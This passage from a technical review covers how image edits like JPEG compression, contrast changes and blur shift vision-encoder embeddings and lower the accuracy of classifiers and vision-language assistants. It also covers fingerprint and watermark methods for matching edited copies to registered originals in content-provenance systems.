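JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast lower accuracy by 0.2 to 4.6 percentage points. These figures are averages over the settings in each range, so the strongest setting probably lowers it more. A drop of a few points can be large relative to a good classifier's error rate. For example, JPEG compression raises the zero-shot error on Food101 from 8.0% to 12.6%, an increase of more than half.

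The accuracy losses are small given how far the embeddings move. If the average DivergenceRadius of 0.084 for JPEG is correct, the two most different versions of a photograph are 0.12 to 0.17 apart in CLIP. That is well beyond the safe drift in the worked example, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is still 95% of its original value. Either most margins are wider than in the example, or most of the movement is in directions that don't change the answer.

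With the same encoder, the same edit can also lower scores by very different amounts on different datasets. Changing the contrast lowers the linear classifier's score by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 2.3 points on Food101. The embeddings of food pictures may drift more, or the margins between similar dishes may be narrower. The two classifiers also come from different training runs, since Liu and colleagues trained the Food101 one themselves. The zero-shot and linear columns use different encoders, so comparing them can't establish which type of classifier is more stable.

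The change in accuracy understates how many answers change, because images that go from wrong to right offset those that go from right to wrong. If an edit raised the correct answer's lead as often as it lowered it, the two groups would nearly cancel out. Accuracy fell in all 36 comparisons in the table, so the edits tend to reduce that lead. Random movement could cause part of the reduction, since a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 wrong ones and any of them may gain on the correct one.

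JPEG compression raises depth-estimation error by about 6%, and frost raises it by about a third. Changing the contrast leaves the error the same to two decimal places. Depth estimation relies mainly on the patch vectors, so drift in the whole-image embedding is only an indirect guide to these errors.

### Can drift predict the loss?

Liu and colleagues argue that drift can change a model's answer, and they support this in three ways. First, they correlate average drift with average loss of accuracy across the nine edits. On ImageNet, the correlation is 0.92 for zero-shot classification and 0.89 for the linear classifier, where 1 would mean that all nine points lie on a rising line. On Food101, the correlations are 0.94 and 0.93. Using the smallest cosine instead of DivergenceRadius changes each correlation by at most 0.01.

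Second, the researchers compare images under a single edit. For depth, they rank the test images by drift, divide them into four equal groups and plot each group's average drift against its average error. The error rises roughly linearly with drift, and for classification, accuracy falls in a similar way. Third, they fit a linear regression on half of the images and use it to predict performance on the other half from drift alone. They report small mean squared errors.

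The comparison between edits has only nine data points. Even if these were independent, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.89 would run from about 0.55 to 0.98. The four correlations also share the same nine edits and only two encoders, so they are far from four separate confirmations. In zero-shot classification on ImageNet, frosted glass, defocus blur and frost lowered accuracy by 7.0 to 9.4 points, while the other six edits lowered it by 1.1 to 4.9. A high correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between severe and mild damage. It doesn't establish that drift can rank JPEG compression, brightening and contrast, which matter most in ordinary use.

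Averaging within groups makes the relationship between drift and accuracy look much stronger than it is for individual images. Suppose that accuracy is 70%, 66.7%, 63.3% and 60% in four groups of increasing drift. The four averages lie on a straight line, but the correlation between an image's group and whether its answer is right is only about 0.08 in magnitude. Drift would then help estimate the accuracy of a large batch, but it would be almost no help in deciding whether to trust a single answer.

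The small prediction errors are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't compare their regression with a baseline that predicts the same average depth error for every photograph. If depth errors differ by only about 0.1 metres from one photograph to another, that baseline would also have a small mean squared error, about 0.01.

Drift may not be the cause of the lost accuracy. Blur moves the embedding, but it also removes detail that any classifier would need, so the missing detail could cause both the drift and the lost accuracy. The images that drift most may be harder to classify even before editing, for instance because the subject is small. The plots for single edits can't rule this out because they show accuracy on edited images, not the loss compared with the originals.

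Drift is therefore a reasonable warning sign. To find out whether it causes the errors, researchers would need to reduce the drift without restoring the lost detail and see whether the answers improve. Some recent studies of systems that combine an encoder with a language model come close to this test.

### Assistants that answer questions about images

A vision-language assistant, such as GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL, answers questions about images. In open models, an encoder usually computes patch vectors from the image, and a small network called a connector converts them into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then produces the answer from these vectors and the question. An edit to the image first changes the patch vectors, but the connector and language model can amplify or absorb that change.

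*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open assistants with 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths. Its main results are averages over nine of the assistants. It used 869 questions from MMBench, which tests perception and reasoning, and 532 from the harder, exam-style MMMU-Pro.

How bad an image looked was a poor predictor of how much the assistants' scores fell. Strong darkening lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points, while the mildest frosted-glass blur, which scrambles pixels over short distances, lowered them by 8.1. Automatic contrast adjustment made no difference, removing all colour lowered scores by 3.2 points, and turning the image upside down lowered them by 10.3. Strong resampling caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. JPEG compression and other edits that leave shapes in place mostly had little effect.

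This resembles the zero-shot results for CLIP, where frosted glass lowers the score by 9.4 points and brightening lowers it by 2.1. The similarity suggests much of the damage begins in the encoder. Saxena and colleagues propose that scrambling and resampling disturb the small patterns within each patch, while brightness changes preserve them, but they did not test this explanation.

Mild frosted glass did more harm than strong frosted glass on both benchmarks. The researchers take this as evidence that how severe an edit looks doesn't determine how difficult it is for a model. It could also mean that their strength levels for this effect don't increase steadily.

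Language models can partly compensate for a poor image by guessing from the question. To measure this, the researchers removed the images. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Mild frosted glass lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 5.5 points, a smaller drop than on MMBench but almost half of the 11.9 points that the images contributed. A benchmark that models can largely answer from text alone makes them look robust to edits.

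### JPEG quality and benchmark rankings

Even compression that people can hardly see may change which assistant appears better. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave nine assistants the same questions with the images saved at the default JPEG setting and at quality 70, 80 and 90. The relative-depth part of the BLINK benchmark marks two points in a photograph and asks which is closer to the camera. On this test, the assistants' ranking changed considerably between settings, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro changed rank. On MME, a benchmark that depends more on general knowledge, only one pair of assistants changed places.

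The small size of the test explains much of this. All the BLINK relative-depth scores that Feng and colleagues report are multiples of 1/85, so the test apparently has 85 questions, each worth about 1.2 points. With the standard markers, the models in second to sixth place answered 66, 66, 65, 65 and 64 questions correctly, so one or two changed answers are enough to reorder them.

The margins on the leaderboard were tiny, so the JPEG result shows that compression can change a few answers, but not that any assistant became much worse. The researchers present the JPEG results as ranks, which don't show how large the changes were. Some answers might also have changed on a second run with identical files, because commercial assistants don't always answer consistently.

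Other choices had effects at least as large. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from a larger collection of similar tasks, and the models' ranking changed with the choice of questions alone. Replacing the round markers with square ones lowered InternVL3-8B's score from 65 correct answers to 54 and its rank from fourth to eighth. The researchers recommend fixing the JPEG quality or using lossless files, and treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap substantially. The second recommendation matters more when models differ by only one or two questions.

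### Which edits can an assistant notice?

An assistant might ignore compression because its encoder barely responds to it, or because its language model doesn't use the encoder's response. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) looked for the weakest edit that each of 20 assistants could notice. The researchers showed an assistant an original and an edited version, asked whether there was a noticeable difference, and strengthened the edit until the assistant answered yes and gave a consistent explanation. Twelve people did a similar task in a laboratory, looking for flicker between the two versions.

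People noticed most edits much earlier than the assistants did, but some assistants noticed JPEG compression before people did. On average, people first noticed it at about quality 48, while GPT-4o noticed it at about 60, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 57 and the largest InternVL2.5 model at 55. But 12 of the 20 assistants did not notice it until the quality fell below 6, and one of these never noticed it reliably at any setting.

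These thresholds measure what an assistant can report, which is not the same as what its encoder records. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if its explanation was missing, meaningless or contradictory, and this rule removed over 80% of answers for some small models. A high threshold can therefore reflect a weak language model.

A comparison within the Qwen2.5-VL family shows how much the processing after the encoder can affect the answer. The versions with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters are all listed as having an encoder of the same design and size. In a preliminary test with changes of contrast, the smallest version reported a difference 89% of the time, compared with 6% for the middle one and 8% for the largest. The smallest version's high rate may reflect a tendency to answer yes rather than better perception, since it answered yes 75% of the time even for the weakest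 changes, which people typically could not see.

Chen and colleagues also measured drift in four encoders directly, using the cosine between original and edited embeddings. Contrast level 10 left the embeddings slightly closer to the original than level 5 did, which the researchers interpret as a blind spot. A simpler explanation is their contrast formula, an S-shaped curve whose slope at mid-grey is about 1.16 at level 5 and 1.04 at level 10. A slope of 1 would leave mid-tone contrast unchanged. Level 10 compresses the darkest and brightest areas more than level 5 does, but it keeps the mid-tones closer to the original, which may be why the embeddings changed less.

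### Lost information, the encoder and the language model

When an edit lowers an assistant's score, the image may no longer contain the answer, or the model may fail to use what remains. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, separate the two by retraining. Let *L*(*X*, θ) be the score of a model with parameters θ on the original images *X*, and let θ* be the parameters that work best on the compressed images *X̂*. The total loss is then

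$$L(X,\theta)-L(\hat X,\theta)=\underbrace{L(X,\theta)-L(\hat X,\theta^*)}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{L(\hat X,\theta^*)-L(\hat X,\theta)}_{\text{generalisation gap}}.$$

No training can close the information gap, because compression has removed what the model needs. The generalisation gap comes from the model's unfamiliarity with compressed images. The researchers estimated both by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL to improve its encoder's handling of JPEG images:

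| | SEEDBench (general questions) | POPE (is an object present?) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed images | 73.8 | 86.2 |
| JPEG images, original model | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| JPEG images, fine-tuned model | 64.3 | 79.4 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 28% | 81% |

Most of the information needed for POPE had therefore survived. The recovered shares are minimum estimates of the generalisation gap, since better training might recover more. The split between lost information and the generalisation gap depends heavily on the task, and one reason may be that POPE accepts only yes or no. A model that answers no whenever a picture looks bad would score poorly on POPE even if its encoder still represented the object.

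The study tested only extreme compression, at JPEG qualities of 1, 3, 5 and 6, so its results are weak evidence about a photograph saved at quality 80. Even in this range, the damage varies by task. When quality dropped from 6 to 1, an older Qwen assistant's POPE score fell from 82.3 to 75.7, while its score for reading text fell from 311 to 173 out of 1,000.

The team also retrained the encoder so that its vectors for compressed images matched the original encoder's vectors for uncompressed ones, which directly reduces drift. This raised the JPEG scores by 12.6 points on POPE and 12.9 on SEEDBench, averaged over the compression levels. The language model stayed the same, so the encoder's response to compression accounts for a substantial part of the drop in scores at these extreme settings.

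Moving the vectors back has not helped in the same way with milder edits. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) connected one DINOv3 encoder to four assistants through newly trained connectors. They applied blur, noise, exposure changes, and JPEG compression at quality 70, 45 and 25. They trained a separate network, called a recovery module, to turn the patch vectors of an edited image into those of the original. They then compared scores with and without this module, and with and without further training of the connector.

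With the connector unchanged, the recovery module raised the score in only 6 of 36 combinations of assistant and benchmark. Further training of the connector on the recovered vectors raised it in 33. Once the connector had been trained on edited images, the recovery module was mostly unnecessary, and adding it gave a better result in only 10 combinations. For LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes, the scores were:

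| | Original connector | Further trained connector |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors straight from the encoder | 58.99 | 59.74 |
| Vectors after recovery | 58.82 | 59.67 |

In the main experiment, the recovery module did not bring the vectors closer to the originals when Zhu and colleagues measured them on a sample of GQA images, so the experiment can't show that drift doesn't matter. A second module, trained on more varied photographs, did bring them closer on ImageNet. With the original connector, this module raised LLaVA-1.5's scores on two benchmarks and lowered them on five, all by about 0.3 points or less. This is better evidence that reducing drift doesn't necessarily improve answers, although the researchers measured drift and answers on different images.

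The benefit of training the connector is also only partly specific to edits. When the researchers continued the training with vectors from unedited images only, the GQA score rose from 58.82 to 59.35, a gain of 0.53 points, compared with 0.85 when they included edited images. All these scores average results on unedited, moderately edited and heavily edited images, so they don't show how much the edits lowered the score. If the edits lowered it only slightly, no method could have gained much by correcting for them.

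This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. At JPEG quality 6 or below, the loss of accuracy is certainly very large and the drift presumably is too, so correcting the encoder helps. With milder edits, much of the remaining drift may lie in directions that the connector and language model hardly use.

The later stages also lose visual information from unedited images. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector and tried to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. Assistants tended to do worse on questions about poorly reconstructed areas. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) traced visual information through the layers of LLaVA-OneVision's language model, where it increased over the early layers and then declined. On three of six tests, including outlining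 the main object, the language model's vectors did worse than those of the original SigLIP encoder. Neither study tested edited images, so how much these later losses add to the effect of an edit remains unmeasured.

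## Finding the original of an edited copy

Provenance services look for the originals of edited copies because copies often lose the record of the image's origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching a signed record of an image's origin and edits, called a manifest. The signature is valid only for the exact file, so recompressing or resizing the image invalidates it. Some platforms also remove the manifest, for instance because their software does not support the standard, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*.

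A service can find a lost manifest by using what C2PA calls a soft binding, which is either an invisible watermark in the pixels or a fingerprint computed from them. An embedding can serve as the fingerprint. The service keeps a registry with the fingerprint of each known image. When somebody submits a copy without a manifest, the service searches the registry for the fingerprint closest to the copy's.

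European law adds to the demand. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave older systems until 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers both. A fingerprint adds nothing to the image, so it could hardly count as a mark on its own, but it can link the image to a manifest that records how it was made.

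### Copies and look-alikes

*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) counts two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional picture. If someone photographs a cup twice, one second apart, the second photograph is not a copy of the first. A cropped, grey and captioned version of the first photograph is a copy, although it looks much less like the original. An encoder used to find copies therefore has to ignore some large differences caused by editing and still detect some tiny differences between separate photographs.

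*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) orders the possible relations between two images from strict to loose: identical files, nearly identical files (such as a recompressed version), edited copies, pictures of the same object, and pictures of the same kind of object. The boundaries are not always sharp. For example, a photograph of a printed picture has the same source as the original picture, but it is also a photograph of a physical object.

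Even building a test set requires a decision about such cases. Douze and colleagues removed pairs that showed the same thing and looked like edited copies. To find them, they needed a working copy detector, which they describe as a chicken-and-egg problem, so they used an in-house detector with a strict threshold.

### Why the best match is not enough

A registry needs a threshold, a score below which it reports no match, because it also receives images nobody has registered. For those, even the highest-scoring result is wrong. Douze and colleagues report that most queries in deployed systems have no match. A search engine can instead show its results in order and let the user choose.

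One threshold has to work for every image, which is harder than putting the candidates for each image in the right order. Here is an example with invented cosine similarities:

| | Plain product photo | Holiday photo |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the true original | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Score of the closest unrelated image | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Both searches rank the original first. But a similarity threshold high enough to reject the unrelated product photo, which scores 0.90, also rejects the holiday photo's original, which scores 0.75.

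The size of the registry determines how strict the threshold must be. Let *N* be the number of registered images and *p* the false-match rate, the share of comparisons between unrelated images that pass the threshold. An unregistered image then produces on average

$$E=Np$$

false matches. With *p* at 1 in 10 million, the result depends entirely on *N*:

| Registry size | False-match rate | Expected false matches per unregistered image |
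|---|---|---|
| 98,985 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0099 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 |

An encoder and threshold that produce one false match per hundred unregistered images in a registry of 100,000 produce ten per image in a registry of 100 million. Returning to one per hundred requires a false-match rate per comparison that is a thousand times lower. A registry of 100 million is not unusually large. Douze and colleagues report that Facebook's system in 2021 compared billions of images a day with hundreds of millions of stored ones.

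*E* is the average number of false matches, not the probability of having one. One picture of a popular phone case might match hundreds of registered pictures while most other images match none. The probability of at least one false match is at most *Np*, which is a useful limit when *Np* is 0.0099 but not when it is 10, since a probability can't exceed 1.

### Training an encoder to find copies

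Douze and colleagues built a dataset, DISC21, for a public competition in copy detection. It has a million reference images and, according to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022), 50,000 development queries. Only 10,000 of these queries are copies of a reference image. Software made about 60% of the edits, and people made the rest by hand. The organisers adjusted the difficulty until existing methods scored between 10% and 40%, so the edits are harder than those a platform usually receives.

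The competition's measure, micro average precision, is calculated by sorting the candidate matches for all queries into one list by score, and it is higher when correct matches are nearer the top. An encoder therefore does well only if its scores are comparable between queries. Published results on DISC21 need some caution. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, a 2026 paper, explains that competitors could test themselves without limit on half of the development queries, and that more papers report results on that half than on the final test set. Repeated testing makes it easy to tune a method to those images.

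Pizzi and colleagues showed that self-supervised training is not enough for copy detection, although it seems well suited to the task because it rewards similar embeddings for altered views of one picture. Their encoder, SSCD, starts from the self-supervised method SimCLR and beats it by 48 percentage points on DISC21. Douze and colleagues were more positive about self-supervised encoders, writing that they are "directly optimizing for image copy detection".

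One reason lies in SimCLR's loss. For the embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ of two altered versions of a picture, it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over the other embeddings in the batch and τ is a fixed scale. Adding the same amount to all of a picture's similarities multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. The loss rewards the right order for each picture, but it does not directly make a score of 0.8 mean the same for two different pictures.

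SSCD adds a second term that pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour among the other pictures:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{j}\|z_i-z_j\|\Big).$$

Here *N* is the number of embeddings in the batch, and *j* runs only over embeddings of different source pictures. The push is inversely proportional to the distance, so it is ten times as strong at 0.1 as at 1. This thins out crowded regions, like the one around the product photo in the example, and makes distances in different regions more comparable.

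When SimCLR was trained with more weight on this term, copy detection improved significantly, but a linear classifier on the embeddings became worse at recognising ImageNet's classes. This is direct evidence that the two tasks compete, since the term pushes apart the embeddings of all pictures, including those of the same class. DINOv2's training also includes a term of this kind, but CLIP's does not.

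SSCD differs from SimCLR in other ways too:

- **It keeps the last layer.** SSCD uses the same output in training and in search, whereas users of SimCLR normally discard the final layer.
- **It trains on stronger edits.** Half of the training views get a strong blur. Others get rotation, text, emoji or JPEG compression. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that blur makes the encoder rely less on the fine noise common in real copies.
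- **It trains on partial copies.** A small share of the views blend two pictures or paste a rectangle from one into another, and the loss counts the result as a match for both sources.
- **It gives strong local responses more weight.** Where SimCLR averages a feature over the image, SSCD averages the cubes and takes the cube root. For responses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2 and SSCD's is about 3.2.

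An optional step corrects the scores after training. For each query, the system finds the most similar images in a background collection, averages their similarities, and subtracts a multiple of this average from the query's scores. Suppose the background images in the earlier example score 0.90 for the product photo and 0.40 for the holiday photo. Subtracting the full average leaves the true originals at 0.05 and 0.35 and both unrelated images at 0, so a single threshold can now separate them. Pizzi and colleagues caution that this step may hide matches for content that resembles the background collection.

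### A test with 98,985 registered images

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni published the most relevant comparison, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, in October 2026. They work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software, and state that the company developed none of the methods they tested.

Their main test used product photographs from Amazon listings, each 1,024 pixels on its longer side. The registry held 5,000 originals and 93,985 photographs of other products. The researchers applied 35 kinds of edit to 2,000 of the originals, then used 21 methods to try to match the edited copies to their originals. A method succeeded only if it ranked the right original first and the score passed the threshold.

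To set the thresholds, they applied the same edits to photographs of products that were not in the registry. Half of these photographs determined the threshold for each method, and the other half served to check it. This table gives the results for 12 of the methods at a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million:

| Method | Type | Original ranked first | Original found at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
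| ISC21 winner | Trained for copies | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD (ResNet-50) | Trained for copies | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2, base size | General encoder | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2, small | General encoder | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | General encoder | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| PDQ with flips and quarter turns | Perceptual hash | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| PDQ | Perceptual hash | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| pHash, 256 bits | Perceptual hash | 58.9% | 49.2% |
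| ISCC, 256 bits | Perceptual hash | 56.1% | 45.8% |
| ISCC, 64 bits | Perceptual hash | 55.8% | 42.7% |
| pHash, 64 bits | Perceptual hash | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| Average hash | Perceptual hash | 50.3% | 0% |

The ISC21 winner is the encoder that won the competition's track for single embeddings. A perceptual hash is a short binary code meant to change little when somebody edits the image. PDQ comes from Meta, and ISCC is an international standard. (The totals imply 36 queries per photograph, so the unedited original seems to count as well. Leaving it out would lower the percentages in the last column by less than two points.)

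OpenCLIP ranked the original first almost as often as DINOv2 did, but found only about half as many originals when scores had to pass a threshold. Plain PDQ ranked far fewer originals first than OpenCLIP but found more with the threshold applied. Unrelated products must often score highly in OpenCLIP, so its threshold has to be higher. This may be because OpenCLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and many different products fit nearly the same caption. DINOv2's training also spreads embeddings out, which may contribute to the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways, including patch size.

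On the second half of the unregistered photographs, the thresholds kept false matches near or below the expected 0.0099 per query. The small DINOv2 wrongly matched 180 of 26,820 queries (0.7%), and PDQ wrongly matched 267 (1.0%).

This test has too few comparisons to set much stricter thresholds. The 27,684 queries used to set the threshold gave about 2.7 billion comparisons with the registry. A false-match rate of 1 in 10 million allows about 274 false matches among them, and 1 in 100 million allows about 27. A rate of 1 in a billion would allow fewer than three, and Kazempourradi and colleagues require at least five. A registry of 100 million images would need a rate of 1 in 10 billion, which is a hundred times lower than 1 in 100 million, the lowest of these rates that meets their minimum.

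Lowering the allowed rate of false matches from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million reduced SSCD's result from 71.2% to 69.7% and the small DINOv2's from 61.2% to 57.1%. At the stricter rate, the 64-bit versions of pHash and ISCC had no usable threshold, because unrelated photographs shared identical codes too often. The average hash apparently had none even at 1 in 10 million.

The advantage of training an encoder to detect copies also depends on the collection. On a subset of DISC21, micro average precision was 0.917 for the ISC21 winner, 0.795 for SSCD and 0.444 for the small DINOv2. On the product photographs, the three scored 0.815, 0.763 and 0.703. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that results on DISC21 overstate the gap, partly because the specialised encoders were trained with the same editing software that produced many of its queries. DISC21's edits may also be harder, which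 would widen the gap between good and mediocre methods.

The comparison may not matter much for a commercial service, because the published weights of SSCD and the ISC21 winner were trained on DISC21, whose licence excludes commercial use. DINOv2's licence allows commercial use.

### Which edits cause the misses

Compression, brightness and contrast hardly affected which image came first. Cropping, rotation and pasting did:

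| Edit | Perceptual hashes: original ranked first | Encoders: original ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 75, 50 and 30 | Almost always | Almost always |
| Brightness | Almost always | Almost always |
| Contrast | Almost always | Almost always |
| Central crop to 70% of width and height | PDQ 0%, ISCC 12% | Small DINOv2 91%, SSCD 98% |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | PDQ 0%, others close to 0% | DINOv2 usually still succeeds |
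| Pasting at half size onto another photograph | 0% | At most 58% (ISC21 winner) |
| Placing in a screenshot | 0% | At most 18% (ISC21 winner) |

The size of the photographs helps explain the JPEG result, because shrinking a 1,024-pixel image to the usual 224 pixels averages out most of the compression damage. Retrieval could be much worse for thumbnails.

Perceptual hashes change little when a picture's brightness or contrast changes. pHash, for example, computes the strengths of a few coarse wave patterns in a greyscale version of the picture and records whether each is above or below the median. Raising the contrast multiplies all the strengths by about the same factor, so the comparisons stay the same. Raising the brightness changes only the strength of the flat pattern. Cropping changes the hash more because it moves the content relative to every pattern.

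ISCC trims plain borders before it computes its code, so it was the only hash that still worked after padding added 25% around the picture. But on noisy copies it ranked only 52% of the originals first, compared with 100% for PDQ.

Compression and changes of tone can still cause a model to miss a match once a threshold applies, even if it ranks the original first. About 15 of the 35 edits were compression, rescaling or what the researchers call photometric changes, such as brightness, contrast, blur and noise. With the unedited original, they make up 16 of each photograph's 36 versions. OpenCLIP's 35.6% corresponds to about 13 versions. Even if it found no cropped or rotated pictures, it must have missed roughly a fifth of these 16 because the drift from a mild edit lowered the score below the threshold, although it ranked almost all of their originals first.

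For the small DINOv2, the gap between 87.7% and 61.2% is nearly ten of the 36 versions. Many of these are large crops and rotations of 15 degrees or more, where DINOv2 often ranked the original first but the score rarely passed the threshold. It also missed some matches because of noise, text and emoji.

The overall percentages weight every edit equally, so they depend on which edits the researchers chose, including five crops but only three JPEG settings. PDQ's 49.5% is equivalent to matching about 18 versions, just over the 16 that were unchanged or mildly edited. PDQ might do nearly as well as an encoder on a platform that only shrinks and recompresses uploads, but every method would fail most of the time on a platform where people mostly share screenshots.

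Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested edits to only part of a picture, such as pasting in something else or changing the colour of one area. SSCD ranked the original first for 97.9% of these images and the small DINOv2 for 93.4%, compared with 74.6% for PDQ and 50.2% for ISCC. But scores fell steeply as the edited area grew. SSCD's score passed a threshold similar to the main one for 99% of images with 1% of their area edited, but for only 33% of those with a quarter edited. A match also doesn't show that the picture is intact, because a method that finds the original despite an edit doesn't flag the edit.

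### Near-identical catalogue photographs

Encoders rarely confused two photographs of the same product. Such confusion was the original worry about copy detection. At a threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of unregistered images, SSCD had the highest error rate on these pairs, at 0.7%. The rate was 0.3% for the base-size DINOv2 and almost zero for the small one.

Most of the trouble came from pictures that are almost identical but belong to different products. Amazon's catalogue shows the same artwork on phone cases for different models, for example, and the same ring with another stone. Before the main test, the researchers removed such pairs. They treated two unedited photographs as copies if PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2 gave them a very high similarity, and this rule excluded 6,015 pictures from the registry and 486 of the 2,000 unregistered ones. They then repeated the evaluation with a weaker rule,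 which required two of the three methods to agree, and with no rule at all. These are the shares of originals found at 1 in 10 million:

| Method | Any one method flags the pair | Two methods agree | Nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 75.5% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD (ResNet-50) | 71.2% | 51.2% | 21.7% |
| DINOv2, base size | 65.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| DINOv2, small | 61.2% | 54.4% | 19.2% |
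| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 35.6% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.1% | 21.4% |

When near-copies are not removed, the choice of method hardly matters, because a few of them can use up the whole allowance of false matches. In the main test, the allowance was about 274. If eight unregistered photographs each have one near-identical counterpart in the registry, and all 36 versions of each photograph match it, they produce 288 false matches. The threshold then has to rise until most of these matches fail, and most true copies fail with them.

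Each method finds only 17% to 22% of a photograph's 36 versions, or about six to eight. Sixteen of the 36 have no change or a mild one, so each method misses more than half of even these. In an uncleaned catalogue, routine compression and tone changes are therefore enough to make a registry miss the original.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the cleaning rule. SSCD is 6.2 points ahead of the base-size DINOv2 under the main rule and 2.5 points behind under the weaker one. SSCD was one of the methods used to decide which pairs the main rule removed, so the rule removed the pairs that SSCD would have confused most confidently. PDQ and the base-size DINOv2 were also used, but their scores fell less under the weaker rule. The ISC21 winner was not used and leads under both rules, which makes its advantage more convincing than SSCD's.

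A second check doesn't solve the problem. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared each query with its best match by looking for small distinctive points that appear in both pictures in the same arrangement. Requiring 12 such points lowered the small DINOv2's false matches from 180 to 104 and its success rate from 61.2% to 60.4%. Removing every false match in the half that set the thresholds required 278 points, which lowered the success rate to 20.6%. Two pictures of the same artwork on different phone cases match in their details as well as in their overall appearance.

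More training can't remove this limit either. Suppose a shop sells a case in red and blue, and makes the blue picture by recolouring the red one. Somebody else could recolour the red picture the same way and get identical pixels. The registry should match that person's picture to the red original as an edited copy, but treat the shop's blue picture as a separate product. No encoder can do both, because identical pixels always give identical embeddings.

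Encoders that are invariant to more edits are more prone to this problem. The test used 54 recoloured or remounted versions of registered photographs, which gave 216 queries. SSCD matched 139 of the queries to the registered photograph, the small DINOv2 96, PDQ 31 and pHash 3. The hashes are less tolerant of such changes, but the previous table shows that less invariance does not solve the problem. PDQ's success rate also fell by more than half when the near-copies were left in, so some of them must be close enough for a hash to match them by mistake.

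*MONET* (2026) describes an image collection whose creators used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates that a perceptual hash had missed. The creators also found false matches among pictures that shared a template.

The remedy therefore lies mostly in the registry. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend grouping the variants of a design under one entry if the service is meant to identify the artwork. If it must find the exact file that somebody signed, they recommend treating a match as a pointer to possible manifests instead of an identification. This is reasonable, but choosing among those manifests then requires a person or information outside the image.

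### Combining fingerprints with a watermark

The other kind of soft binding, a watermark, hides an identifier in the pixels before publication. To test the two together, the researchers added the TrustMark watermark to the registered photographs and applied the same edits. TrustMark recovered the exact identifier from 62% of the copies, and the small DINOv2 found the original for 61%. At least one of the two worked for 69%.

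If the watermark and DINOv2 failed independently, at least one would have worked for about 85% of the copies (1 − 0.38 × 0.39). The actual figure is much lower because both usually fail on large crops, strong rotations, screenshots and pasted pictures. On smaller changes, the watermark worked better for noise, text and emoji, while DINOv2 worked better for padding, skew and a rotation of 5 degrees.

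Adding a watermark is also an edit, and even this nearly invisible one changed some fingerprints so much that the marked photograph no longer matched its unmarked original. This happened in 0.3% of cases for PDQ, 5.7% for the small DINOv2, 17.7% for SSCD and 62.0% for ISCC. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute ISCC's result to its trimming of plain borders, since a faint signal in a white background changes what it trims. When the registry held ISCC codes of the unmarked photographs, the share of edited copies it found fell from 47% to 19%. A service that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should therefore add the watermark first and compute the fingerprint from the version it publishes.

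## Verifying images with short codes and watermarks

A base-size DINOv2 embedding has 768 numbers and takes up 3,072 bytes at the usual 32 bits per number. A verification system can replace it with a binary code of, say, 96 bits, which fits in 12 bytes. Software compares two codes by counting the bits that differ. Such codes need little storage and are fast to search, and a watermark can carry a short one inside the image.

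### From an embedding to bits

One common method uses random hyperplanes. The system draws a random vector *r*, taking each coordinate from a normal distribution, and records which side of the corresponding hyperplane the embedding *v* lies on:

$$h_r(v)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r\cdot v\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{if } r\cdot v<0\end{cases}$$

Each random vector gives one bit, so a 96-bit code needs 96 vectors. The system draws them once and uses them for every image.

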